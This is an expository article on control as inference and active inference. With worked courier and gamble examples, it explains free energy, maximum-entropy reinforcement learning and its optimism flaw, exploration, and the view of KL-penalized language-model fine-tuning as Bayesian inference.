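# Control as inference and active inference: frameworks that write goals as probabilities

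## Beliefs, goals and planning treated as inference

Control as inference and active inference are mathematical frameworks that describe how an agent chooses actions. Control as inference developed in engineering and machine learning, and active inference in neuroscience. Both treat planning as probabilistic inference, the same kind of problem as diagnosing a patient from a cough and a fever. Both also express the agent's goals as probabilities, whereas most theories of decision-making keep goals and probabilities separate.

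The standard picture goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern in the 1940s and Savage in the 1950s. An agent has probabilities for what is true and utilities for what it wants. For each action, it multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a courier earns 10 euros for a parcel that arrives on time and nothing for a late one. She can cross the river by a bridge, where only a traffic jam would make her late, or by a tunnel, which gets her there on time 60% of the time. She puts the chance of a jam at 20%, so the bridge is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 euros and the tunnel 6, and she takes the bridge. If she then hears a radio report of a jam and raises her probability of one to 69%, the bridge is worth only about 3 euros, and she takes the tunnel even though the fee hasn't changed.

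Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, describe this picture as having two distinct entities, probabilities for beliefs and returns for desires. They add that the two play the same role in the formula for expected value, which only multiplies them. This symmetry makes it possible to move a goal from one side of the product to the other.

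### The basic terms

The usual model for a series of such choices is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action, and a reward, a number assigned to each state and action. For the courier, the state is the junction where she stands and the minutes she has left, an action is a turn, and the reward is the fee on delivery. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "at the river, always take the bridge".

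In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent receives only observations that depend on the state, not the state itself. The courier, for example, hears the radio but cannot see the bridge. *Follow the Winners* (De Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) uses the same definition for language models that operate software, where the model reads and writes text but cannot see the true state of the system.

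An agent in that position has to infer the state. To apply Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the radio reports a jam 90% of the time when there is one and 10% when there is none. The probability of a jam with a report is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability of a jam given the report is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), the 69% above. Rosas and colleagues note that a belief updated this way contains everything from the past that bears on the hidden state, so one can treat the belief as the state and return to an ordinary Markov decision process.

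All of these numbers are part of the courier's generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden states, observations and actions. She uses it both to infer and to predict, for instance that she will hear a jam report on 26% of days.

Two measures of uncertainty recur in both frameworks. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the jam report carries a surprise of −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution: 0.69 nats for a fair coin, 0.50 for the courier's 20–80 belief about the jam, zero for a certainty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution Q lies from another distribution P:

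KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(s) ln ( Q(s) / P(s) )

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the courier ignores the radio and keeps her belief at 20%, it is 0.52 nats from the one Bayes' rule gives.

### Free energy as a bound on surprise

With two hidden states anyone can do the sum that gave 0.26. With millions of them the sum is usually out of reach, and exact use of Bayes' rule goes with it. Variational inference is the common way out. It picks a manageable distribution Q(s) over the hidden states and adjusts it to lower a quantity that needs no such sum over every possible explanation, the variational free energy:

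F = Σ Q(s) ln ( Q(s) / P(o, s) )

Here o is the observation and P(o, s) comes straight from the generative model. The joint probability P(o, s) equals P(s | o) × P(o), and putting this into the formula splits F in two:

F = KL( Q(s) ‖ P(s | o) ) − ln P(o)

The last term is the surprise. A KL divergence is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal exactly when Q is the correct posterior. The courier who keeps her old 20% has a free energy of 1.86 nats, which is the surprise of 1.35 plus the KL divergence of 0.52 between her belief and the correct posterior (the sum is off by 0.01 because of rounding). If she updates correctly, her free energy is 1.35 nats. In machine learning, the same bound is usually written with its sign reversed, as a lower bound on the log-probability of the data.

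An agent can therefore lower F by improving Q, which amounts to perception. Once Q is right, the agent can lower F further only by acting to get less surprising observations. Active inference bases its account of behaviour on this second way of lowering F.

### Putting the goal into the model

A courier can use a generative model to infer what is likely, but that alone will not get a parcel across a river. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, call such inference "value-free" and observe that it must be biased towards valuable states to produce useful behaviour. Both frameworks do this by putting the goal into the probability model, either as something to condition on or as something to expect, and then inferring the actions.

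Conditioning is the easier version to follow. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities, and plans by computing their posterior given that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. Before any radio report, the courier starts with even odds on the two routes, then works out which one she probably took, as if she already knew that the parcel had arrived on time. The bridge gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the tunnel 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so after rescaling the bridge has probability 0.57. For rewards that come in degrees, control as inference adds an invented yes-or-no "optimality variable", whose probability of "yes" rises exponentially with reward, and conditions on "yes".

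A courier who draws her route from the posterior takes the tunnel 43% of the time, whereas one who maximizes expected utility always takes the bridge. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) makes a more general criticism: earlier schemes, including control as inference and active inference, altered the objective to fit planning into Bayesian form. An agent that plans by inference may therefore have a slightly different objective from the agent it was meant to reproduce.

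Active inference represents goals by changing a distribution already in the model, rather than adding a variable, so that the model gives high probability to what the agent wants. Suppose the courier's preference for on-time delivery is written as a standing expectation of 99% that her parcels arrive on time. Under that expectation, an on-time arrival has a surprise of 0.01 nats and a late one 4.61. She averages these values using her forecast for each route. The bridge, with a forecast 20% risk of lateness, has an average surprise of 0.93 nats and the tunnel 1.85, so she takes the bridge. The full score, expected free energy, also credits a plan for the information she expects to gain from it.

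In *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Adamiat, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a controller from simulated spiking neurons that drives a car out of a valley. An extra factor in the generative model, rather than an explicit reward function, encodes the observations the controller should prefer, and ordinary inference on the extended model yields the engine commands. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) distinguishes active inference, which encodes goals through priors, from control as inference, which encodes them through conditioning.

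It is less clear how much the contrast matters. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (Imohiosen, Watson and Peters, 2020) brings the two constructions very close together. Engineers often define a machine's cost as the squared distance between where it is and where it should be. The logarithm of a Gaussian is also a negative squared distance, up to a constant and a scale factor, so an engineer can replace the cost with an imaginary sensor that has already read "on target". The weight of the cost becomes the sensor's precision, the inverse of its variance, so a stronger preference corresponds to a more precise sensor. A single sum of free energies then covers the whole timeline. The terms for the past compare the model with real measurements to estimate the state, and the terms for the future compare it with desired measurements to find the controls.

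### Where the idea came from

These frameworks have their earliest source in a similarity between two engineering problems. Control is the problem of finding the best way to steer a system, such as choosing the thrust that brings a rocket to its target on the least fuel (the introductory example in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026). Filtering is the problem of finding the best estimate of where the rocket is from noisy readings. Kalman and Bucy (1961) described a duality principle that lets results on linear control carry over to filtering. For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the uncertainty of the estimate and the cost still to come follow the same type of equation, one running forward in time and the other backward.

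Kalman's duality proved hard to extend beyond the linear case. Todorov (2008), in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, argued that it was an artefact of the linear setting, because it paired the cost with the variance of the estimate instead of the inverse of the variance. Correcting this gives a general rule that also covers non-linear systems, in which probability is proportional to the exponential of minus the remaining cost. However, only some control problems have a counterpart in estimation, namely those in which the control cost is the KL divergence between the system's controlled and uncontrolled dynamics. This is a reason to doubt that every goal has a natural translation into a probability.

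Machine-learning researchers came to the idea from statistics. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, mapped a learning procedure that Hinton had published in 1989 onto expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between estimating hidden variables and refitting the model. This let them prove that, under certain circumstances, the procedure raises the average reward even when it makes large changes to its parameters. Attias's planner followed in 2003. Hilbert Kappen, from 2005, and Todorov, in 2006, worked out families of control problems. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces these families to one underlying graphical model. Todorov's version lets the agent set the probabilities of the next state directly, while Kappen's starts from random motion in continuous time. In neuroscience,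 Karl Friston, Jean Daunizeau and Stefan Kiebel published *Reinforcement learning or active inference?* in 2009, one of the papers that Millidge and colleagues cite for the idea that the mechanisms of perception can also select actions.

### A fact about agents or a convention of modellers

Goal–belief separation is the claim that an agent's goals and beliefs are distinct parts of it, and that each can change without the other. Control as inference and active inference represent both as probabilities, which raises the question of whether the separation is a fact about agents or a convention of the people who model them.

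The distinction between beliefs and desires can be defended as a fact about agents on the grounds that beliefs should change to match the world while desires call for changing the world (philosophers call this difference "direction of fit"), and that an agent that merges the two will behave differently from one that keeps them separate. The case for treating the distinction as a convention is that many pairs of probabilities and utilities fit the same pattern of choice, so the modeller chooses where to draw the line between them.

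Rosas and colleagues construct such pairs with a method known as a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. They multiply the probability of each outcome by a factor that rises with its utility, rescale the probabilities, and divide the utility by the same factor. With a factor of 1 + 0.1 × utility, an on-time arrival gets a factor of 2 and a late one a factor of 1. Applied to the courier, the method produces a colleague who gives the bridge an 89% chance of an on-time arrival instead of 80%, gives the tunnel 75% instead of 60%, and values punctuality at 5 euros instead of 10. The colleague rates the bridge at 4.44 euros and the tunnel at 3.75, and so also takes the bridge. The algebra guarantees that the two rank every other plan the same way too. The colleague is more optimistic and cares less about punctuality, but an observer who sees only their choices can't tell them apart. A log of actual arrivals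 would show that the original courier's forecasts are accurate, but it would help only an observer who could learn each courier's forecasts from something other than their choices.

The two comparisons of the frameworks also disagree about how important it is to separate goals from the model of the world. Millidge and colleagues hold that control as inference keeps a truthful model strictly separate from its goals, while active inference biases the model itself. In their view, active inference therefore loses a degree of freedom, because the channel that carries the preferences cannot also carry an undistorted account of what the agent will observe. Imohiosen and colleagues consider the difference less important, since they see the optimality variable as merely a general way to write a cost as a log-probability. But their own equivalence requires the cost to concern the same quantities that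 the agent observes, and the observation model to switch, at the present moment, from the noise of real sensors to the weights of the cost. Their construction therefore still separates evidence from goals, with evidence before the present and goals after it.

It helps to put the dispute to particular agents, and three questions do most of the work.

For the standard courier, the goal is represented by the 10-euro fee. In Attias's method, it is the event that the calculation conditions on, and in active inference it is the 99% probability.

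An observer who can read the fee in the standard courier's model knows what she wants without knowing what she believes about the traffic. But if the observer sees only her choices, they cannot tell whether the fee is 10 euros or 5 unless they also know how likely she thinks each route is to succeed.

An agent that uses one number for both its goal and its prediction can mistake what it wants for what will happen. Suppose the courier keeps a single probability of arriving on time and sets it to 99% because she wants to be on time. When a customer calls to ask whether a parcel will arrive by noon, she consults that number, promises that it will, and takes the bridge. One parcel in five comes late, and nothing in her model shows that the 99% was a goal rather than a prediction.

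## Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and the agent that expects to be lucky

Attias's courier conditions on a single event, the parcel arriving on time. For rewards that come in degrees, control as inference conditions on the optimality variable instead. Levine gives the standard construction, which leads to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect high reward while keeping its actions varied. Applied exactly, the same construction also produces an agent that overestimates how lucky it will be.

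A choice between two actions shows this. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is 0.6. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore always chooses the safe action.

### From rewards to a probability of success

Levine gives every time step its own optimality variable O, which is "yes" if the agent did well at that step. Its probability depends on the reward r and on a temperature α:

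P(O = yes | s, a) = exp( r(s, a) / α )

A low temperature turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, no reward may be above zero, which we can ensure by subtracting the largest reward from all of them. In the example, subtracting 3 leaves −2 for the safe action, 0 for a win and −3 for a loss. At temperature 1, the probabilities of "yes" are 0.135, 1 and 0.050 respectively.

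Levine grants that the exponential looks arbitrary at first. Its merit appears when the agent conditions on "yes" at every step of a trajectory, a whole sequence of states and actions. Multiplying the probabilities for the separate steps adds up the rewards in the exponent, so with a uniform prior over actions Bayes' rule gives

P(trajectory | yes throughout) ∝ P(the world produces it) × exp( total reward / α )

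The gamble has only three trajectories:

| Trajectory | Prior | Probability of "yes" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe, receive 1 | 0.50 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 36% |
| Gamble and win 3 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 53% |
| Gamble and lose | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 11% |

An agent that draws its action from this posterior gambles 64% of the time. Under the posterior, a gamble has an 83% chance of winning, although the true chance is 20%.

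### Working backward through time

Nobody can list every trajectory of a long task. With ten actions and fifty steps there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of actions alone. Levine instead computes backward messages, β(s, a), each of which is the probability of "yes" from the present step to the end, given the current state and action. At the last step the message is just exp(r/α). Each earlier message follows from the later ones:

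β(s, a) = exp( r(s, a) / α ) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

Here s′ is the next state and β(s′) is the average message over the actions available there. The agent then picks each action with probability proportional to its message. For the gamble, the messages are 0.240 and 0.135, which again gives probabilities of 64% and 36%.

Taking logarithms turns the messages into values. Write Q(s, a) for α ln β(s, a) and V(s) for α ln β(s). Apart from a constant that comes from the uniform prior,

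V(s) = α ln Σ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

This is a "soft" maximum. If one action has a much higher value than the others, V is almost equal to that value, and if several are close to the highest, they all contribute. In a deterministic world the recursion becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), so an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. This is the Bellman equation, the basic rule of dynamic programming, with the soft maximum in place of the usual one.

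In a world with chance in it, the recursion becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp( V(s′) / α )

An ordinary Bellman equation would use the average of V(s′) here. The logarithm of an average exponential is weighted heavily toward the best outcome, so one very good possibility can outweigh several likely bad ones. With the original rewards, the gamble has a value of ln(0.2 × e³ + 0.8 × e⁰) = 1.57, compared with 1 for the safe action.

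### Hindsight in place of a forecast

The 83% is correct as an inference about the past. If most people knew only that someone had bought a lottery ticket and was now rich, they would rightly conclude that the ticket had won. But using the same figure to decide whether to buy a ticket is a mistake.

Under its posterior, the agent expects to earn 1.96 per round. It actually earns 0.74, less than the 0.80 it would get by choosing between the two actions with equal probability. Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse, even though it should bring the agent closer to ordinary reward maximization. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent gambles 92% of the time and estimates its chance of winning at 99%.

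Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, call the error "optimistic inference", in which the posterior settles on lucky states that no policy could bring about. Levine explains it as the behaviour of an agent that believes it can change the world's dynamics in its favour, subject to a penalty. Rosas and colleagues derive this penalty for a general family of Bellman equations as the temperature times the KL divergence between the probabilities the agent would like and the true ones. In the gamble, raising the probability of winning from 20% to 83% lifts the expected payoff from 0.60 to 2.50 and incurs a penalty of 0.93. Subtracting the penalty from the new payoff gives the 1.57 from before, which is the most the agent could get with any probability of winning.

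### Holding the world fixed

Levine's repair is to forbid the purchase. The agent approximates the posterior with a distribution over trajectories in which the starting state and the transition probabilities must be the true ones, so that only the policy π can vary. It then looks for the policy that brings this distribution as close as possible to the posterior, measured by KL divergence. The transition probabilities appear on both sides and cancel. What remains is to maximize the expected sum, over all time steps, of

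r(s, a) + α × (entropy of π in state s)

The second term is the entropy bonus that gives the method its name. It comes from the uniform prior over actions. The KL divergence from that prior acts as a penalty on policies that favour some actions over others, and the penalty is smallest for the policy with the most entropy. The temperature sets the weight of entropy relative to reward.

Solving this problem backward from the last step gives the soft Bellman equation:

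Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = α ln Σ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

The resulting policy is called soft-optimal. It picks each action with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α), which is proportional to the exponential of Q(s, a) / α, the action's value divided by the temperature.

The repair changes only the first line. Exact conditioning exponentiates the payoffs and then averages them, while the repaired agent averages them and then exponentiates. It values the gamble at 0.6 and the safe action at 1, so the weights are e^0.6 = 1.82 and e¹ = 2.72, and it gambles 40% of the time. Its estimate of the chance of winning stays at 20%.

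The repaired agent still gambles more often than a reward maximizer would, because of the entropy bonus. It scores 0.84 in reward and 0.67 in entropy, for a total of 1.51, whereas always playing safe would score 1 in reward and 0 in entropy. Lowering the temperature now makes the agent gamble less, as intended. It gambles 31% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and this rate falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero.

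Soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies these equations when the transition probabilities are unknown. One neural network, the critic, estimates Q from recorded experience. Its target is the reward just received plus the value of the next state, which includes the entropy bonus. A second network, the actor, is trained toward the soft-optimal policy for the current Q. Because the critic is trained to reduce squared error, its estimates approach an average over next states, weighted by how often each one actually occurs. A gamble that wins one time in five counts as one win in five in that average, so the agent does not value it as if the odds were better.

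*FLAG* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the optimality variable and addresses a weakness of the usual actor, which draws its actions from a single bell curve. In one test, a point has to reach any one of four targets placed symmetrically around it. The entropy bonus favours a policy that could head for any of the four, but a bell curve has only one peak. Levine describes the same problem in a related family of methods, which fit a policy to past actions weighted by their reward. If the actions −1 and +1 both earn high reward and 0 earns low reward, the best-fitting bell curve centres on 0. *FLAG* replaces the bell curve with a flow model, a network that turns random noise into actions, and searches for improvements near each action the model generates. It finds the targets with as few as two sampled actions per update, while the methods it is compared with fail with eight or fewer.

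### Whether the repair makes the separation a fact

The repair restores the rule, implicit for the standard courier, that wanting an outcome must not change one's estimate of how likely it is. Bayes' rule does not enforce this. Applied to Levine's model, it yields 83%, so the modeler has to fix the probability at 20%. Levine first calls this step somewhat unsatisfying, then shows that it is an instance of structured variational inference, a recognized technique that restricts the form of the approximating distribution. But the technique allows many restrictions and does not itself provide a reason for choosing this one. Millidge and colleagues express the reason as the agent's belief that it controls the world only through its actions.

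If the line between goals and beliefs is a modelling convention, moving it should not change what the agent does, and this holds for parts of Levine's model. Any preference in the prior over actions can be moved into the reward. At temperature 1, an agent that starts with two-to-one odds in favour of gambling acts exactly like one that starts with even odds and receives an extra reward of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for gambling. Discounting can also represent either a preference for earlier rewards or a belief about the future. An agent that values rewards 10% less for each step of delay makes the same plans as one that expects a 10% chance, at every step, that everything will end.

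The agent cannot control the odds of winning. Letting the goal influence its estimate of those odds raises its rate of gambling from 40% to 64% and cuts its average earnings from 0.84 to 0.74.

A defender of the convention view can answer that the 64% can be described another way. Suppose an agent believes the true probability of 20%, values a payoff of r at e^r, and picks actions in proportion to their expected value. This agent has accurate beliefs and loves risk, and it gambles exactly as often as the optimist. Rosas and colleagues show that such redescriptions are possible quite generally, because a modeller can move an agent's attitude to risk between its utilities and the way it averages over outcomes.

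An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the optimist from the risk-lover, as with the two couriers who always choose alike, but their forecasts differ. When asked how much cash to set aside for tomorrow, the optimist expects to win five gambles in six, while the risk-lover expects to win one in five and is right. An agent that must forecast as well as choose therefore needs an estimate of the odds that its preferences don't affect, which counts against the claim that separating the two is only bookkeeping.

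Anyone who can inspect the model can easily find the goal in the likelihood of the optimality variable. The logarithm of that likelihood, multiplied by the temperature, gives the reward up to the constant subtracted at the start, and calculating it doesn't require the transition probabilities. It is much harder to infer the goal from the policy. At temperature 1, a 40–60 split between the actions shows that their values differ by 0.4, but this fits a 20% chance of a payoff of 3 and a 10% chance of a payoff of 6 equally well.

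### Which inference counts as planning

The trouble might come from the particular calculation, not from planning by inference in general. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) point out that the literature uses the phrase for several calculations. Marginal inference, the kind used above, sums over all trajectories. Maximum-a-posteriori (MAP) inference picks the single most probable trajectory. Marginal MAP, a hybrid of the two, sums over the states and then picks the best fixed sequence of actions.

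All of these maximize a quantity with the same reward and dynamics terms and differ only in how they count entropy. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that planning corresponds to another way of counting, which includes the entropy of the next state given the current state and action but leaves out the entropy of the actions. Unlike marginal MAP, planning lets later actions depend on what has happened by then.

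Their formula includes a risk parameter λ, which acts as the inverse of the temperature. For any λ above zero, the agent still seeks risk. At λ = 1 the gamble scores 1.57 and the safe action 1, as before, and because nothing now rewards variety, the agent gambles every time. It switches to the safe action only when λ falls below about 0.45, and it maximizes expected reward in general only as λ approaches zero. MAP also chooses the gamble, because its most probable trajectory is "gamble and win".

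In that limit the problem becomes a linear program with the true transition probabilities as constraints. This fits the account in which the agent is penalized for optimism. The penalty for assuming odds that differ from the true ones is the KL divergence divided by λ, so it grows without limit as λ shrinks. Levine's fix amounts to making the penalty infinite, while a finite penalty separates the agent's beliefs from its goals only partially, and more so when λ is smaller.

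Nuijten and colleagues say that the change in entropy term removes optimism and turns marginal inference into the maximization of expected reward. At λ = 1 this holds only if the approximating distribution also keeps the true transition probabilities. Otherwise the new term stops the agent from acting at random, but the agent is still optimistic, as the gamble shows.

How much this matters depends on how much chance there is in the environment. It doesn't matter in a deterministic one, where each action has only one possible outcome. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the older kinds of inference are adequate only where chance plays a small part. They base this on theory and on tests with artificial problems and tasks from the International Planning Competition.

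### Ignorance about the environment

So far the agent has known that the gamble wins one time in five. In reinforcement learning it usually has to learn the odds, and the framework then fails in a second way, almost the reverse of the first. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) isolates this failure in a problem with one unknown action. The first action gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. All the others give slightly less than 1.

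With many rounds ahead, the agent should try the second action once and then stick with whichever action turns out best. The second action has a 50% probability of being optimal. Control as inference assigns it a far lower probability because the calculation uses only its expected reward, which is zero. This ignores the agent's uncertainty, so the agent has no reason to learn. At temperature 1, it picks the second action about 4% of the time if there are ten actions and 0.4% of the time if there are a hundred.

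O'Donoghue and colleagues measure each agent's performance by its regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the answer from the start. The best possible strategy has an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one possible world from its beliefs and acts as if it were real, has a regret of 2. The regret of soft Q-learning, which uses the soft Bellman equation without a separate actor, grows in proportion to the number of actions even at the best temperature.

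The same weakness appears in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent has to go right at every step to find it. Thompson sampling performs well as the grid grows, but soft Q-learning does not. O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the algorithms neural networks and an image of the grid. They add that algorithms from the inference framework can perform extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty, which helps to explain their popularity.

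Their remedy, K-learning, uses the same logarithm of an average exponential that made the gambler rash, but averages over what the agent doesn't know about the environment. It values the unknown action at ln(0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁻²) = 1.33, compared with 1 for the known action. In more complex tasks, K-learning approximates this with a bonus for each action that shrinks each time the agent tries it. Optimism suits this case because a single try permanently removes the uncertainty, whereas playing the 20% gamble teaches the agent nothing about the next round. K-learning's regret in this problem is at most 2.2, however many actions there are.

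Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) redefine the optimality variable in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*. Their paper completes the earlier one, which O'Donoghue also co-wrote, more than it disputes it. They define optimality as the event that the best policy would pass through a given state and take a given action there, rather than as an invented variable linked to reward by an exponential. This event is either true or false of the unknown environment, and they infer its probability from everything the agent has observed.

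Their example is a chain of states whose last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Each step toward it carries a tiny penalty, and the agent may leave at any point without penalty. The only sensible plans are to leave at once or to go all the way. Soft Q-learning in effect chooses between leaving and continuing with equal probability at every state, so the number of attempts it needs to reach the end roughly doubles with each added state, to about a million for a chain of twenty.

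Computing the correct probability that each action is optimal, state by state, does not help, because that probability is also 50% everywhere. The agent has to condition on having acted optimally so far. Once it has taken a step along the chain, it can have acted optimally only if the reward at the end is +1. It therefore treats that reward as certain and continues, reaching the end after two attempts on average. This works because the agent uses the certainty only to keep to a plan it has begun. As a forecast, the certainty would be no better founded than the gambler's 83%, since the reward is still −1 half the time.

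Calculating the exact probability takes too much computation in most tasks, so Tarbouriech and colleagues derive an approximation called VAPOR, which sets the amount of optimism and the weight of the entropy bonus separately for each state and action. VAPOR reaches the end of the chain on the first attempt, and a version with neural networks also improved performance on DeepSea and Atari games.

### Inference over whole policies

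The more recent *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* treats the policy as the unknown, and avoids both the optimality variable and the need to hold the dynamics fixed. Each deterministic policy, a rule that always does the same thing in the same state, gets a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return. The agent draws a policy from this distribution and follows it. States and rewards then follow their ordinary probabilities, and the agent never conditions on how they turn out, so its goal cannot affect its beliefs about the world.

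For a single choice, the result matches that of Levine's repaired agent. The policies "gamble" and "play safe" have expected returns of 0.6 and 1, which again gives probabilities of 40% and 60%. The two methods differ when the agent can return to a state it has already visited. A small example in the paper shows that the entropy bonus can make an agent more likely to choose an action that has no other advantage.

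The agent has two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The second gives no reward and returns the agent to the same choice with probability ρ; otherwise the episode ends. Always taking the second action gives a total reward of 0, and always taking the first gives 1, so inference over policies assigns the second action a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 27%, whatever ρ is. For the soft-optimal agent at temperature 1, solving the soft Bellman equation gives the second action a probability of 27% when ρ is 0, 45% when it is 0.5 and 78% when it is 0.9. The probability rises with ρ because the agent gets another entropy bonus each time it faces the choice. Levine notes more generally that the maximum-entropy objective draws an agent toward states where it can keep its actions varied.

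The agent loses less reward than one would expect from the 78%. With ρ at 0.9, the soft-optimal agent collects the reward of 1 in about 74% of episodes, because it gets many chances to choose again. An agent that draws one policy from the posterior and keeps to it collects the reward in 73%. But anyone who reads the soft-optimal policy as a record of the agent's preferences will conclude that it prefers the action that gives no reward.

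## A language model fine-tuned against a reward

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every possible reply to a prompt. Developers first train it to predict text that people have written, then usually fine-tune it towards replies that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second network learns from those comparisons to score replies, and the developers adjust the language model to raise its average score minus a penalty for distance from the model they started with, called the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that the model that maximizes this penalized score is a Bayesian posterior with the reference model as its prior.

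Conditioning on success made the gambling agent overestimate its luck because its environment contained chance. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) treats writing as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. A model writing a single reply cannot make the gambling agent's mistake, because the token it chooses fully determines the next state. The problem can return when a model searches the web or runs code, because it doesn't choose the results.

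### The optimum as a posterior

Write π₀(y) for the probability of reply y under the reference model, r(y) for its reward and β for the penalty weight. Fine-tuning looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Writing out the KL divergence brings everything under one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln ( π(y) / [ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets doesn't sum to one over all replies. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

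π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

Applying Bayes' rule to Levine's optimality variable gives the same distribution, with β as the temperature. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. When β is 1, π* is then the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. In the terms of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, π* is the soft-optimal policy with the reference model replacing the uniform prior.

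Suppose the reference model answers a question curtly 90% of the time and in a friendly way 10% of the time. The curt reply has a reward of 0, the friendly reply has a reward of 2, and β is 1. Multiplying each reply's probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.9 for the curt reply and 0.1 × e² = 0.739 for the friendly one, which add up to 1.639. Dividing by this sum gives the probabilities after fine-tuning, 0.549 for the curt reply and 0.451 for the friendly one. This policy scores 0.49 on the objective. The unchanged reference model would score 0.2, and always giving the friendly reply would score −0.30, because the penalty of 2.30 exceeds the reward of 2.

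At a β of 10 the friendly reply gets a probability of only 12%, and at 0.1 the model gives practically no other.

### Dropping the penalty

With no penalty, the best policy always gives the friendly reply. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and argue that the flaw is in the objective rather than in the reward or the search. Even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly and training covered every possible text, the optimal model would still repeat its single best reply. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarization, story generation and code.

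Many developers now train on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that without a penalty every distribution over the correct answers is equally good, from an even spread to endless repetition of one of them. In practice, training still settles on one of these distributions. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simplified model with a fixed list of answers, that two standard algorithms eventually put all the probability on a single answer if the learning rate is small enough.

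A tiny penalty, by contrast, has a definite optimum. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model conditioned on the answer being correct. If three correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, their probabilities become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same proportions as before. The reference model therefore not only slows training but also determines how probability is divided among answers with equal reward.

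### One model, two histories

Suppose a second team starts from a reference model that gives the curt and the friendly reply equally often. The team sets the reward at 0 for the curt reply and −0.197 for the friendly one, again with β at 1. The products are 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.821 = 0.411, and the probabilities are 0.549 and 0.451. The two teams have produced the same model, so nobody can tell from the finished model alone whether its team strongly rewarded friendliness, as the first did, or mildly discouraged it, as the second did.

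The second reward combines the first with the first reference model's preference for the curt reply. That model favoured the curt reply by nine to one, so subtracting the natural logarithm of 9 from the first reward gives 2 − 2.197 = −0.197. The two couriers who always choose alike differ by a similar exchange between probability and utility, which follows a general method that Rosas and colleagues describe. Both pairs are examples of what theorists call an identifiability problem.

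### The implicit reward

Anyone who also has the reference model can undo the multiplication. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln ( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β ln Z

For the first team's model, the logarithms are ln(0.549/0.9) = −0.494 for the curt reply and ln(0.451/0.1) = 1.506 for the friendly one. Adding ln Z, which is 0.494, gives the original rewards of 0 and 2. Computing Z requires a sum over every possible reply, but we don't need it to find the difference between the rewards, because the two logarithms also differ by 2.

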